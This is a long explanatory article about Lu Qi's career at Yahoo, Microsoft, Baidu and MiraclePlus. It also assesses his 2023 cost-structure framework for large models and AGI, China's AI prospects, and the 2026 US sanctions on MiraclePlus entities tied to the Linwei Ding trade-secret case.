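# Lu Qi's talks on large models and the coming of AGI

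## Who is Lu Qi, and what had he done in AI before 2023?

Lu Qi (陆奇, often written Qi Lu in English) is a Chinese-American software engineer and executive who runs MiraclePlus (奇绩创坛), a startup accelerator in Beijing. In 2023, within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, he gave several talks in Chinese that circulated widely as "My Worldview of Large Models" (我的大模型世界观), arguing that large models open a new technological era on the way to AGI. Chinese technology audiences had reason to listen to him because he had run Bing and Office at Microsoft, managed the search company Baidu while it tried to rebuild itself around AI, and known Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for years before ChatGPT existed.

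A large model (大模型) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of data and usable for many tasks. The Chinese term is looser than "large language model". *人工智能大模型* (2023), an essay in a Hong Kong bimonthly, equates it with "foundation model", includes systems that handle images as well as text, and acknowledges that writers disagree about what the term covers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. An accelerator gives young companies a small investment and a few months of coaching in return for shares; MiraclePlus pays each startup $300,000 for 7%.

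### From file systems to search

Lu earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Fudan University in 1984, a master's there in 1987, and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1996. *Dr. Qi Lu*, a CV on the website of the German software company SAP, gives these dates and lists him on a committee of SAP's supervisory board. He did his doctoral research on distributed file systems, which let many users share files across a network, so he did not start out as an AI researcher. After two years at an IBM research laboratory, he joined Yahoo as an engineer in 1998. A former colleague said of Yahoo's search work that "Qi was there from the very beginning" (McClatchy Newspapers, 2008). Lu stayed for ten years and finished in charge of engineering for search and advertising technology.

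Microsoft named Lu president of its Online Services Group in December 2008, and he led the development of its search engine, Bing. In 2013 the company gave him a larger division that also included Office and Skype. SiliconANGLE's *Doubling down on AI, Baidu hires former top Microsoft exec Qi Lu* (2017) repeated a common description of him as the architect of chief executive Satya Nadella's strategy for AI and bots. His talk "Age of intelligence", which O'Reilly listed in September 2016, gives a fairly clear picture of that strategy at the time. It covered the Bing Knowledge Graph (a database of facts about people, places and things), a similar graph of Microsoft's own, and developer tools for the voice assistant Cortana. None of these was a large model in the 2023 sense. Lu's experience of AI came from shipping search engines and assistants to very large numbers of people. He left Microsoft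 in September 2016 for medical reasons.

### Baidu and "All in AI"

In January 2017, Baidu hired Lu as chief operating officer and group president, and he ran both the technical side of the company and the commercial side, including sales and marketing (Baidu, 2017). Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, called AI "a key strategic focus for the next decade" and described Lu as a leading authority in the field.

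Baidu was in some trouble. It was the smallest of China's three big internet groups, behind Alibaba and Tencent, and had been planning to put 20 billion yuan into online-to-offline services such as food delivery. KrASIA's *Baidu lost its top AI expert LU Qi*, a long account from the week he resigned, says Lu inherited a firm "without the vaguest framework for its AI strategy". That is a bit harsh, since Baidu already employed Andrew Ng, a well-known AI scientist, as its chief scientist. But doing AI research did not give Baidu a business plan. Lu's plan was called "All in AI".

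Much of Lu's work at Baidu was cutting back. He oversaw the sale or spin-off of the food-delivery and mobile health-care units and handled the stock-market listing of the video service iQiyi, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu Shares Sink After Key Executive Steps Aside* (2018). Baidu also made large layoffs in unprofitable units unrelated to AI. Lu kept the products that brought people to Baidu, such as its maps and encyclopedia, and pushed advertising in the newsfeed of its mobile app.

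The ambitious part of Lu's work at Baidu relied on two platforms, the self-driving system Apollo and the voice assistant DuerOS, and he ran the divisions responsible for both. According to KrASIA, Lu wanted an Android-like product in AI that would end Baidu's dependence on advertising. Google gives Android, its phone operating system, to manufacturers for free and makes money from the services that run on it.

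Baidu announced in April 2017 that it would open its self-driving technology to the car industry through a platform called Apollo. It offered code and capabilities for perceiving obstacles, planning a path, controlling the vehicle and running its operating system (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Baidu is going to open source its self-driving technology*, 2017). In July, at Baidu's first conference for AI developers, Lu announced that the source code was on GitHub, a public website for sharing software (Liao, *Baidu's Self-Driving Car Platform Apollo Will Be Open to Developers*, 2017).

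Partners could use as much of Apollo as they liked, rewrite the open code, and either call Baidu's other components over the internet or swap in their own. Baidu also supplied simulation tools based on recorded driving, because a self-driving system needs far more road data than one small developer can gather. More partners would mean more data and shared engineering, which would attract more partners. Baidu (2017) counted over 50 by July, including the carmakers Chery, FAW, Changan and Great Wall, the parts suppliers Bosch and Continental, and the chipmaker Nvidia. Lu called Apollo "the 'Android' of the autonomous driving industry, but more open and more powerful". Baidu hoped that opening the system would also speed up its own development and help it catch Tesla and Google's Waymo. Fortune (2017) reported a second version of the software and a fund of 10 billion yuan ($1.52 billion), added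 in September, to invest in 100 self-driving projects over three years.

Apollo's first version was limited, despite the project's many partners. It could record how a person drove a car and replay the drive, according to a description that The Robot Report took from *MIT Technology Review*. Recognition of nearby objects was due later that year. At the July conference, an American supplier showed two cars that it had converted with Apollo in three days. They completed circuits of a short track, which software that replays a recorded drive can do. Baidu still planned for Apollo to offer fully autonomous driving on city streets and highways by the end of 2020.

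That date passed without it, but in late 2026 Baidu has a large robotaxi service, Apollo Go (萝卜快跑). According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a news report on Baidu's third-quarter results, the service had reached 30 cities by October and driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres, about 34 million of them in the third quarter. It carries paying passengers in Dubai with nobody at the wheel. In London it is still testing on public roads with Uber and Lyft, and in Hong Kong it is testing driverless cars on the airport island. So Lu was right that self-driving would become a real business for Baidu, but his timetable was wrong by years. The business also takes a different form, since Baidu runs a taxi service, whereas an Android for cars would run in other companies' vehicles.

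**DuerOS** was the software behind Duer, Baidu's talking assistant, and Baidu offered it to makers of speakers, televisions and other household devices. The reasoning was the same as with Apollo. If people began speaking their requests to devices at home, Baidu wanted to be the company that answered, whoever had built the device. Baidu also made its own hardware. In February 2017 it hired the young entrepreneur behind Flow, a voice-controlled music app with millions of users, to run its smart-home devices and help develop Duer. He reported directly to Lu, who told XJTLU (2017), the entrepreneur's former university, that the appointment was an "important step".

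DuerOS has been much less prominent than Apollo. Work on it continued after Lu resigned, and Baidu gave the smart-home division its own general manager, who was to report to Li in due course. However, 杨's report on the 2026 results does not mention DuerOS, though it goes through Baidu's AI products one by one. This omission is weak evidence about the product's health, but it does suggest that the assistant never became the second pillar that Lu had in mind.

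The 2026 accounts are also relevant to the larger aim of ending Baidu's reliance on advertising. According to 杨's figures, AI brought in 13.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, or 53% of revenue from what Baidu calls its general business. It was the third quarter in a row that AI's share exceeded half. Cloud infrastructure for AI brought in 8.2 billion, AI applications 2.6 billion, and AI-based marketing, which is still advertising, 2.4 billion. These three categories make up the full total, and robotaxis and voice assistants are not listed separately. Baidu began earning most of its general business revenue from AI nearly eight years after Lu left, mainly by selling computing power.

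### Why he left

On 18 May 2018, Baidu (2018) announced that Lu would step down as chief operating officer in July, after 16 months in the post, but remain vice chairman of the board. Lu cited "personal and family reasons" and said he could no longer work in China full-time. He planned to spend more time with his family in the United States and to move into research and investment.

Baidu's shares, which had risen nearly 60% during Lu's time there by KrASIA's count, fell about 9.5% on the news of his departure, the sharpest drop in almost three years. Analysts at Jefferies wrote that losing its top AI executive made it harder to see how Baidu would earn money from AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu star’s surprising exit casts doubt on company’s ambitions in artificial intelligence*. Yet Baidu's recovery under Lu had come mostly from businesses other than Apollo and DuerOS.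 Bloomberg's *Baidu Tumbles as Star Hire Steps Down After Less Than 2 Years* noted that analysts credited him with a revival in areas such as newsfeed advertising.

A person close to the matter gave a different explanation to 36Kr, KrASIA's parent company. Lu had wanted the search division to drop some of its auctioned advertisements in certain industries to protect Baidu's reputation. The loss of profit would have been small, but four senior managers refused, and by this account the quarrel led to his resignation. This explanation rests on one anonymous source. Lu's own version fits well with his next job, which combined research with investment and divided his time between the two countries, but less well with the job after that, which was entirely in Beijing. Both explanations could be true, and there is no public evidence to decide between them.

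### Y Combinator's China branch and MiraclePlus

Lu's next job came from Altman, then president of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley accelerator that was an early backer of Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's founder, had worked with Lu at Yahoo. TMTPost (2018) reported that Lu spoke at the accelerator's first summer programme in 2005 and that Graham later put him in touch with Altman. Altman (2018) announced the appointment on 14 August in *YC China + Qi Lu*, writing, "I have been trying to recruit Qi for many years." Altman had first raised the idea of a China programme before Lu went to Baidu, according to Fortune's *Y Combinator Is Heading to China* (2018).

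Lu became founding chief executive of YC China and head of YC Research, the accelerator's non-profit laboratory, for which Altman planned a new site in Seattle. Altman wanted to expand in China because he expected a large share of the next decade's biggest technology companies to come from there or the United States, and fewer than 30 of the more than 1,700 companies that had been through Y Combinator were based in China. Lu was to find startups there, raise money in yuan and adapt the American programme to local conditions.

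On 9 May 2019, Y Combinator invited founders to a three-month programme in Beijing in *Applications for YC China Fall 2019 Are Open* (2019). That month, Geoff Ralston replaced Altman as president and Y Combinator first raised the idea of closing its Chinese branch, as Sun reported in *Ex-YC China head Lu Qi on spinning off Y Combinator’s Chinese arm*, based on an interview with Lu. YC China's only group of startups therefore went through the programme while Y Combinator was already considering closing the branch. Lu's team picked 22 companies from more than 1,700 applicants and presented them to investors on 16 November. Y Combinator announced the closure five days later.

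Y Combinator (2019) attributed the decision to its change of leadership, which had brought a return to its "tried and true approach" of supporting startups from Silicon Valley. It said it would still accept Chinese companies into the American programme. It did not blame the trade war, although the Trump administration had been considering limits on American investment in China that September. Lu referred more openly to politics, saying in a statement quoted by Caixin Global (2019) that "under current global conditions" the work had to be "made in China, for China, and belonging to China". The timing supports the leadership explanation, since talk of closing began when Ralston arrived, but the political climate probably did not help the case for staying.

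Lu kept the team and continued as MiraclePlus, with its own money, staff and operations. The new firm's first fund had already raised $55 million by 11 November, ten days before the announcement, according to a regulatory filing cited by AVCJ. He told 36Kr that losing the Y Combinator name would do little harm. The American programme required startups to spend their training period in the United States, which was impractical for most Chinese founders, and many had applied mainly because the name impressed investors at home. MiraclePlus would keep the same model, with two training programmes a year, and would add later rounds of investment. It called for applications to its first programme under the new name in May 2020, according to KrASIA's *MiraclePlus*.

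AI was already part of Lu's plans for MiraclePlus. He said in the Sun interview that cloud computing and open-source software had made it cheap to start an internet company, but that startups building on AI had to process a great deal of data before they had anything to sell. He wanted MiraclePlus to take some of that burden off them.

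## What did Lu argue in 2023, and how has the argument held up?

In 2023, Lu argued that a technological era begins with a change in cost structure. He divided any complex system into a part that takes in information, a part that models the world and reasons about it, and a part that acts. An era begins when the cost of one of these parts shifts from mainly marginal (paid again at every use) to mainly fixed (paid once, before any use). Lu called this shift an inflection point (拐点). He said that information reached it around 1995 or 1996, that large models reached it in 2022–23, and that action would be next.

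Smart Era Software Development's *The New Paradigm of Large Models*, an undated summary in English, sets out the same framework and keeps Chinese definitions of its three parts. It never names Lu, so although it is a reasonable guide to his overall argument, it is a poor guide to his wording, and some of the details may be its author's own.

### The three systems

The information system (信息子系统) gets information from the environment. The model system (模型子系统) represents that information well enough to support reasoning, analysis and planning. The action system (行动子系统) carries out those plans in the environment to achieve the whole system's purpose. A taxi driver, for example, watches the road (information), knows the city (model) and operates the controls (action). A taxi company has the same three systems in its bookings, dispatchers and cars.

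The line between the second and third systems is unclear. The Chinese definitions put planning in the model system, while Smart Era Software Development's English gloss puts it in the action system. The difference matters for AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, because much of what they do is planning.

Maps are the example for information. A driver who needed to find an address in 1990 bought a paper map, and had to buy another for a different city. An online map costs a great deal to build, but each additional lookup costs almost nothing, so people look things up without thinking about it. Smart Era names Google Maps as the example of an inflection point in 1995–96, but Google only launched it in 2005. MapQuest, which went online in 1996, fits better. The economic argument still holds, but the dating is loose, because the web made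 cheap maps possible in the mid-1990s and most people got the benefit years later.

For models, an expert's time is the equivalent of the paper map. Patients pay for a doctor's time at every visit, clients pay for a lawyer's, and training another doctor takes years. A large model replaces part of these recurring costs with one very large bill for training the model.

Smart Era cites OpenAI's GPT series as evidence that this had happened by 2023. GPT-1 (2018) showed that a single model, trained in advance on general text, could beat systems built for particular language tasks. GPT-3 (2020) could do a new task without further training, given a few examples in the user's request or none at all. GPT-3.5 (2022) added training on instructions, which made ChatGPT reliable in conversation. GPT-4 (2023) supported plugins and accepted input other than text.

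GPT-3 matters most to the cost argument. Before it, a company that wanted software to sort complaints and summarise contracts usually had to collect data and train a separate system for each job, so each new task added to the cost. Once one model could do both on request, a single training run covered tasks that its developers had never considered. By that reasoning, the inflection point came in 2020. Lu's date of 2022–23 instead marks when the public began to use such models in large numbers.

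### A worked example

To make the cost claim easier to check, suppose a company spends F = $100 million on training a model and m = $0.01 on computing for each answer. After n answers, the average cost of an answer is F/n + m.

| Answers given | Training cost per answer | Average cost per answer | Fixed share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 | $100.01 | over 99.9% |
| 2 million | $50 | $50.01 | over 99.9% |
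| 100 million | $1 | $1.01 | 99% |
| 10 billion | $0.01 | $0.02 | 50% |
| 100 billion | $0.001 | $0.011 | 9% |

If a human consultation costs $50, the model breaks even after F/(50 − m) answers, or just over two million. After ten billion answers, the model's average cost per answer is 1/2,500 of the cost of a human consultation.

The last column is a problem for Lu's wording. The more people use the model, the smaller the fixed share of total cost becomes, and beyond ten billion answers (F/m) most of the cost is marginal. A successful model therefore moves back toward the cost structure that Lu said it had left behind. The argument works better as a claim about the level of marginal cost. AI use spreads because the cost of one more answer has dropped from $50 to a cent, and the company pays for training to get that drop.

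Developers and map users also face different costs. OpenAI charges developers by the token (a small piece of text, often a word or part of one), so a developer who builds on its models pays for each use rather than a fixed training cost. People who look up an address online usually pay nothing, because a lookup is cheap enough for advertising to cover. Smart Era acknowledges that conversational search will need sources of income beyond advertising, which limits the comparison with maps.

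A developer also has to pay F again for each new model. Smart Era lists five GPT models in about five years. If each new model makes the last one obsolete within a year, the company has to recover its $100 million from one year's answers and then pay for the next model, which will probably cost more.

### What each use costs now

The chatbots of early 2023 mostly answered straight away. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and agents, which may call a model hundreds of times for one task, need far more computing per request. If an agent's task costs $5 instead of a cent, the break-even point against the $50 consultation rises only slightly, to about 2.2 million tasks, but the average cost cannot fall below $5. Ten billion tasks would cost about $50 billion in all, compared with $200 million for ten billion simple answers.

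This weakens Smart Era's prediction of a "Matthew effect", in which organisations with the most computing power, data and capital pull away from everyone else. Part of the reason for expecting this effect is that, in the formula, a firm with more users spreads its training cost over more uses. If each answer costs a cent to produce, the average cost is $0.02 for a firm with ten billion uses and $0.11 for a firm with one billion, more than five times as much. If each task costs $5, the averages are $5.01 and $5.10. Large firms may still win because they can get more chips or better data, but having more users gives them a much smaller cost advantage.

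The figures on running costs are mixed. *通用智能相变后的宏观格局与机遇* ("The landscape and opportunities after the phase change in general intelligence"), a July 2026 note from ShanghaiTech University about a forum there, reports that the cost of inference (running a model after training) has fallen by more than 98% over the past few years. It also reports that big companies, including Uber and Amazon, spent their entire 2026 AI budgets within months. The note gives no source for either claim, so they are rough indications at best.

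The two claims are compatible. The ShanghaiTech note explains them with the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption, because people found more uses for cheaper power. The same passage describes the marginal price of a token as close to zero, but a company that uses an enormous number of tokens can still run through its annual budget by spring.

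Token use in China has grown enormously. Global Times (2026), citing China's National Data Bureau, reported 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion by the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, or roughly 100,000 a day for every person in China. If the price of a token had fallen by 98% over the same period, total spending would still have grown about 28-fold. That is only a guess at the order of magnitude, because the 98% figure covers a vaguer period and is not specific to China. Token counts also overstate the growth in useful work, since an agent can use a great many tokens on one task.

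Zheng Weimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Global Times that the industry was shifting from a "model training factory" to a "token production factory". In Lu's scheme, training is the fixed cost and producing tokens is the marginal cost, so the shift Zheng describes is in the opposite direction from Lu's phrase. Lu's underlying point has held up much better than the phrase, since using a model did become cheap enough for use to grow more than a thousandfold in two years.

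### The action stage

Smart Era gives no date for the action stage. Its examples are robotics, autonomous driving and spatial computing, which places digital content in the physical world. The first two are forms of embodied intelligence (具身智能), meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. Lu had already worked on autonomous driving at Baidu, with Apollo.

Software agents, which act on files, websites and other programs, arrived first, and they fit the framework awkwardly. They count as action under the Chinese definition, since an agent that books a flight has interacted with its environment to reach a goal. But Smart Era's examples all involve the physical world.

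The ShanghaiTech note makes a similar argument about marginal and fixed costs, but avoids this difficulty by adding a stage. In its account, information became cheap in 1995, knowledge in November 2022, and what it calls higher cognition on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Physical AI follows about five years later. The note does not attribute this sequence to Lu or any other speaker, so it shows how this kind of argument had developed by 2026 but is not evidence of his later views.

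According to the note, agents can understand what a person intends, keep to a goal, plan over long stretches, and use tools. In the 2023 framework, the first three abilities belong mainly to the model system. So it makes more sense to see agents as a model system that has become good enough to use tools than as the start of an era of action. By the same reasoning, AGI could arrive before the physical stage, because most intellectual work doesn't require a robot.

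Smart Era claims that, in the physical stage, models that learn language first will generalise better when they have to act. This claim is specific enough to test. The example given is a driver who recognises an elderly pedestrian. The reasoning seems to be that a system with general knowledge of old people will expect the pedestrian to cross slowly, even if its driving data contained few such cases.

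Google DeepMind tested something close to this early on with RT-2, a robot-control model it presented in July 2023. Its researchers took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on recordings of robots at work. RT-2 handled objects and instructions missing from the robot data better than its predecessor did. This supports the claim that general knowledge carries over to physical control, although the web data did not teach the robot new movements. Smart Era's summary is undated, so it may have been written after this result.

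Better generalisation does not by itself make a robot reliable enough to sell. The ShanghaiTech note distinguishes the technical ceiling, which laboratories try to raise, from the "delivery floor" (交付下限) that customers care about, which is the performance they can count on every day in places full of unusual cases. A laboratory might be pleased if a robot packed car parts successfully in 96% of its attempts, but a factory might still find that rate too low.

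The comparison with maps and models is weaker for the cost of action. At 96%, the imagined robot leaves about 40 of every 1,000 parts for somebody to sort out, and that person's wages are a marginal cost, as is the robot itself. If the robot costs $50,000 and handles 500,000 parts before it wears out, it adds $0.10 a part before electricity and repairs, however many robots share the software. Handling ten times as many parts takes about ten times as many robots. Language models also need more chips as use grows, but unlike a robot, one chip can serve many users at once.

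Baidu's robotaxis face the same limit. The company can spread the cost of its driving software over every kilometre, but it needs another car for each extra passenger riding at the same time. Robots and driverless cars may well become cheaper than the people who do this work now, which would be a very large economic change. It would resemble earlier mechanisation more than the spread of online maps, because each job would need a machine that someone has to buy and maintain.

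### Prediction or hindsight

Most of the framework describes events that had already happened when Lu spoke. The information stage was nearly thirty years old, and ChatGPT had been out for months. Smart Era also lists more than a dozen fields that large models would change, from games and shopping to factories and scientific research, but the list covers so much of the economy that it could hardly be wrong.

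Its forecast for investors has a similar weakness. Smart Era borrows from the economist Carlota Perez, who divides a technological revolution into eruption, frenzy, synergy and maturity. It expects an early bubble, then a period in which new firms built on fixed-cost models dominate. It does not say when the bubble will burst or how large it will be, so almost any downturn in AI shares would fit the forecast.

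Lu's claim about the order of the stages is bolder, but history does not obviously support it. Printers paid once for typesetting and then sold cheap copies centuries before the web, and power looms turned much of the cost of weaving into an upfront investment long before computers. A defender of Lu could fairly reply that a loom repeats one movement, whereas he means flexible action guided by reasoning. But that makes the order true more or less by definition, since a machine cannot act on its reasoning before it can reason.

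The extra stage in the ShanghaiTech note adds to the suspicion that Lu's argument was fitted to events in hindsight. Agents turned out to matter before robots did, and the note added an inflection point for them without changing the cost argument. A testable version of the argument would specify a kind of work, a price and a year. For example, it could predict that by 2031 an hour of general warehouse work by a robot, including the cost of human help, will cost less than half of a worker's hourly wage. Smart Era makes no comparable prediction about action, though the ShanghaiTech note does give a rough date for physical AI, around 2030 or 2031.

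## What has Lu said about OpenAI and China's chances, and what has he backed?

Lu credited OpenAI's success to conviction, talent, scale and organisation. He knew Altman and had inside knowledge of Y Combinator, but he never worked at OpenAI.

He and Altman worked together there for about nine months, starting two months after OpenAI published GPT-1. OpenAI had also listed YC Research, the laboratory which Lu later headed, among its donors when it launched in December 2015. But Lu had no part in building the models. He also didn't see OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft from the inside, since he had left Microsoft almost three years before it invested its first $1 billion in July 2019. Lu knew Altman first-hand as a colleague and recruiter, but he probably learned how OpenAI's researchers came to bet on larger language models from conversations and published papers.

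OpenAI's history is the best evidence for scaling. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The parameter count grew 1,500-fold in two years, while the basic design stayed much the same.

Talent alone cannot explain why OpenAI got to ChatGPT first. Google had more money and more AI researchers than OpenAI, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind every GPT model, in 2017.

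Conviction is harder to judge, partly because OpenAI worked on several things at once in its early years. In April 2019 its software beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and that October OpenAI presented a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. It later closed its robotics team. The Dota system used an enormous amount of computing, so OpenAI may well have believed in scale throughout, but it committed to language models later. There is also selection bias, because other laboratories had strong convictions that led nowhere and few people give talks about them.

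OpenAI began as a non-profit, but scaling up required far more money than donors would give, so in March 2019 it set up a company with capped profits. It released GPT-4 in 2023 but came close to falling apart that November, months after Lu's first talks on large models. The board dismissed Altman, then took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### China's chances

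If Lu's explanation of OpenAI is right, China's main difficulty is scale. It has many AI researchers and ambitious founders, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory backed by a hedge fund, showed in January 2025 that a shortage of chips was less of an obstacle than many people had assumed. Its reasoning model R1, which anyone could download, did about as well on several tests as OpenAI's o1, which was only months old. DeepSeek put the final training run for the underlying model at less than $6 million, not counting research and earlier experiments. In terms of Lu's cost argument, the fixed cost for a follower was now much smaller. However, reproducing a result is usually cheaper than finding it first, so R1 was better evidence that China could keep up than that it could lead.

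A year later, some of the people building China's models were still cautious. Representatives of Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Zhipu discussed the country's prospects in January 2026. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reports an assessment that China had no more than a 20% chance of taking the lead. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, doubted that the gap had narrowed.

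China's commerce ministry was far more confident in July. American officials had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies for "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The ministry replied, in a statement carried by Yicai's *美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁* (2026), that Chinese and American models had come out very close together and that some Chinese models already led. It named front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see, as a strength. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

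The ministry was answering a threat of sanctions, so it had a reason to emphasize Chinese strength. Still, the two assessments are compatible, because a country can lead in particular skills and trail overall. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The startups' appeal is perhaps the most useful evidence, since American companies had no obvious reason to defend Chinese models they did not want to use.

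### What MiraclePlus backed

MiraclePlus's terms limit which of these opportunities it can pursue. It pays $300,000 for 7% of a startup, which values the startup at about $4.3 million. Training the $100 million model in the earlier example would cost about 333 times what MiraclePlus invests in a startup, so most of its companies will have to use models that others have trained, or sell things that model builders and users need.

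SiliconFlow (硅基流动), founded in Beijing in August 2023, is a company of the second kind. It runs models for other businesses and charges them for use, so it earns its money from the marginal cost of AI. MiraclePlus joined SiliconFlow's first round of outside investment, announced in January 2024. In February 2025, within days of the excitement over R1, SiliconFlow was offering DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips. Because anyone could download these models, SiliconFlow could sell access to them without paying to train its own. Alibaba's cloud business led a later investment round that year.

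AgiBot (智元机器人), which makes humanoid robots, is closer to Lu's action stage. It was founded in Shanghai in early 2023, and MiraclePlus was among its first investors. AgiBot announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025. That is a large number for such a young industry, but it does not show whether the robots work cheaply enough to replace people.

Both investments fit Lu's argument, but they are weak evidence for it, because MiraclePlus has backed more than 500 young companies, according to Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026). If one startup reaches a value of $1 billion and later investors have halved MiraclePlus's stake to 3.5%, that stake is worth $35 million on paper, enough to fund 116 investments of $300,000. An accelerator can therefore do well while being wrong about nearly every company it picks. Judging Lu's foresight would require the results of the whole portfolio and a comparison with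 other investors who were investing in AI startups at the same time.

### The Ding case and the 2026 sanctions

One disputed investment has brought MiraclePlus more international attention than its successes have. On 19 October 2026, the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Linwei Ding (丁林葳), a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. Four of the five belong to MiraclePlus. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the department's reason for sanctioning each one.

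| Entity | What it is | Ground for the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology (上海至算科技) | Ding's startup | Knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets |
| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management | MiraclePlus's management company | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Phase I | Venture fund in yuan | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
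| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Phase II | Venture fund in yuan | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |
| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan | Partnership wholly owned by Phase I | Ownership or control link to MiraclePlus |

Lu himself is not on the list. The department acted under the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, which became law on 5 January 2023 and allows sanctions on foreigners for significant theft of American trade secrets. The law also lets the president bar a listed company's officers from the United States or impose sanctions on its chief executive. Neither measure appears in the two funds' entries in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

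According to the Justice Department, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of company material about the chips and systems used for AI computing while he worked at Google. He founded Zhisuan in 2023 and applied to MiraclePlus, citing his experience with Google's internal technology. The State Department says he promoted the startup as able to reproduce Google's AI infrastructure for use in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), citing a court order, reports that he also presented it at a MiraclePlus conference.

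On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge acquitted him on the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, but left the theft convictions in place. He was sentenced to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

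The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for shares, but MiraclePlus replied on 20 October that it "did not invest" in the company. In the statement, published by TMTPost, MiraclePlus also said that nobody had contacted it before the listing and that it was trying to get the sanctions lifted.

China's company registry shows Ding as Zhisuan's only shareholder since its founding on 17 October 2023. But Huxiu, which published a detailed commentary by a pseudonymous writer, found an investment agreement in the California court file. The agreement, dated 20 November 2023, commits the Phase II fund to pay 5.026 million yuan for 7%.

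The two sides most likely signed the agreement but never completed it, a possibility Huxiu also raises. American prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, less than four months after the date on the agreement, so the two sides had an obvious reason to stop. Registration can lag behind payment, but a three-year lag would be odd. A bank record would settle the matter, but neither government nor company has published one.

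The sum in the agreement was worth about $700,000 at the time, more than twice what MiraclePlus is known for paying for the same stake. Huxiu treats it as a standard offer, and MiraclePlus may have changed its terms from year to year, so the sum does not show that Ding got special treatment.

**The legal case** is weaker if no money changed hands, because the State Department could then cite only the training programme and the chance to present to investors. Huxiu argues that even a completed investment would be hard to treat as support for theft. The law covers support for the theft itself, and Ding began taking files in May 2022, so money promised in the November 2023 agreement could not have helped him copy documents he already had.

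If Zhisuan's business depended on Google's files, an investor who financed it also helped Ding profit from the theft. Showing this would require evidence that Zhisuan used the stolen material, and Huxiu finds none in what the American government has released. The department has a stronger case for sanctions on Zhisuan itself, because Ding owned the company and promoted it by citing his knowledge of Google's systems.

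By Huxiu's reading, ignorance would not protect MiraclePlus, because the law requires that those who steal or benefit from secrets knew or should have known, but sets no such requirement for those who provide support. The law also doesn't define "significant" support. MiraclePlus was not a party to Ding's trial, so it could not contest the evidence there. All of this gives the government wide discretion, which matters to other accelerators because they give startups the same kinds of support. Few examine the origin of a founder's code before making a small early investment.

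**What the sanctions restrict** is clearer. OFAC lists five measures against each of the two MiraclePlus funds:

- Their property under American jurisdiction is frozen, and all transactions with them are prohibited except imports of goods.
- American financial institutions may not lend either fund more than $10 million in any 12 months, subject to an exception in the law.
- Foreign-exchange transactions under American jurisdiction may not involve them.
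- The same applies to payments through banks.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

Huxiu stresses that five measures is the legal minimum and that these "menu-based" sanctions fall well short of the full American blacklist. They are formally narrower, but the first measure already bans almost all dealings with Americans, so the $10 million limit on loans adds little.

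Startups that have taken MiraclePlus's money are not sanctioned for that alone, since a 7% stake is far from control. But if an American company bought one for $50 million while a listed fund still held 7%, the buyer could not simply pay the fund its $3.5 million. American customers and investors may also decide that the legal checks are not worth the effort. Huxiu reports that MiraclePlus's dollar funds are not on the list, but their investors and banks will have to consider how closely the funds are tied to the listed management company.

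China's commerce ministry objected on 20 October and promised "necessary measures" without naming any. It also said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Chinese law forbids organisations and individuals in China to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, so a Chinese bank with American business could struggle to obey both governments.

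As of early December 2026, a temporary American licence gives companies until 19 January 2027 to wind down transactions with the four MiraclePlus entities. The licence does not cover Zhisuan.
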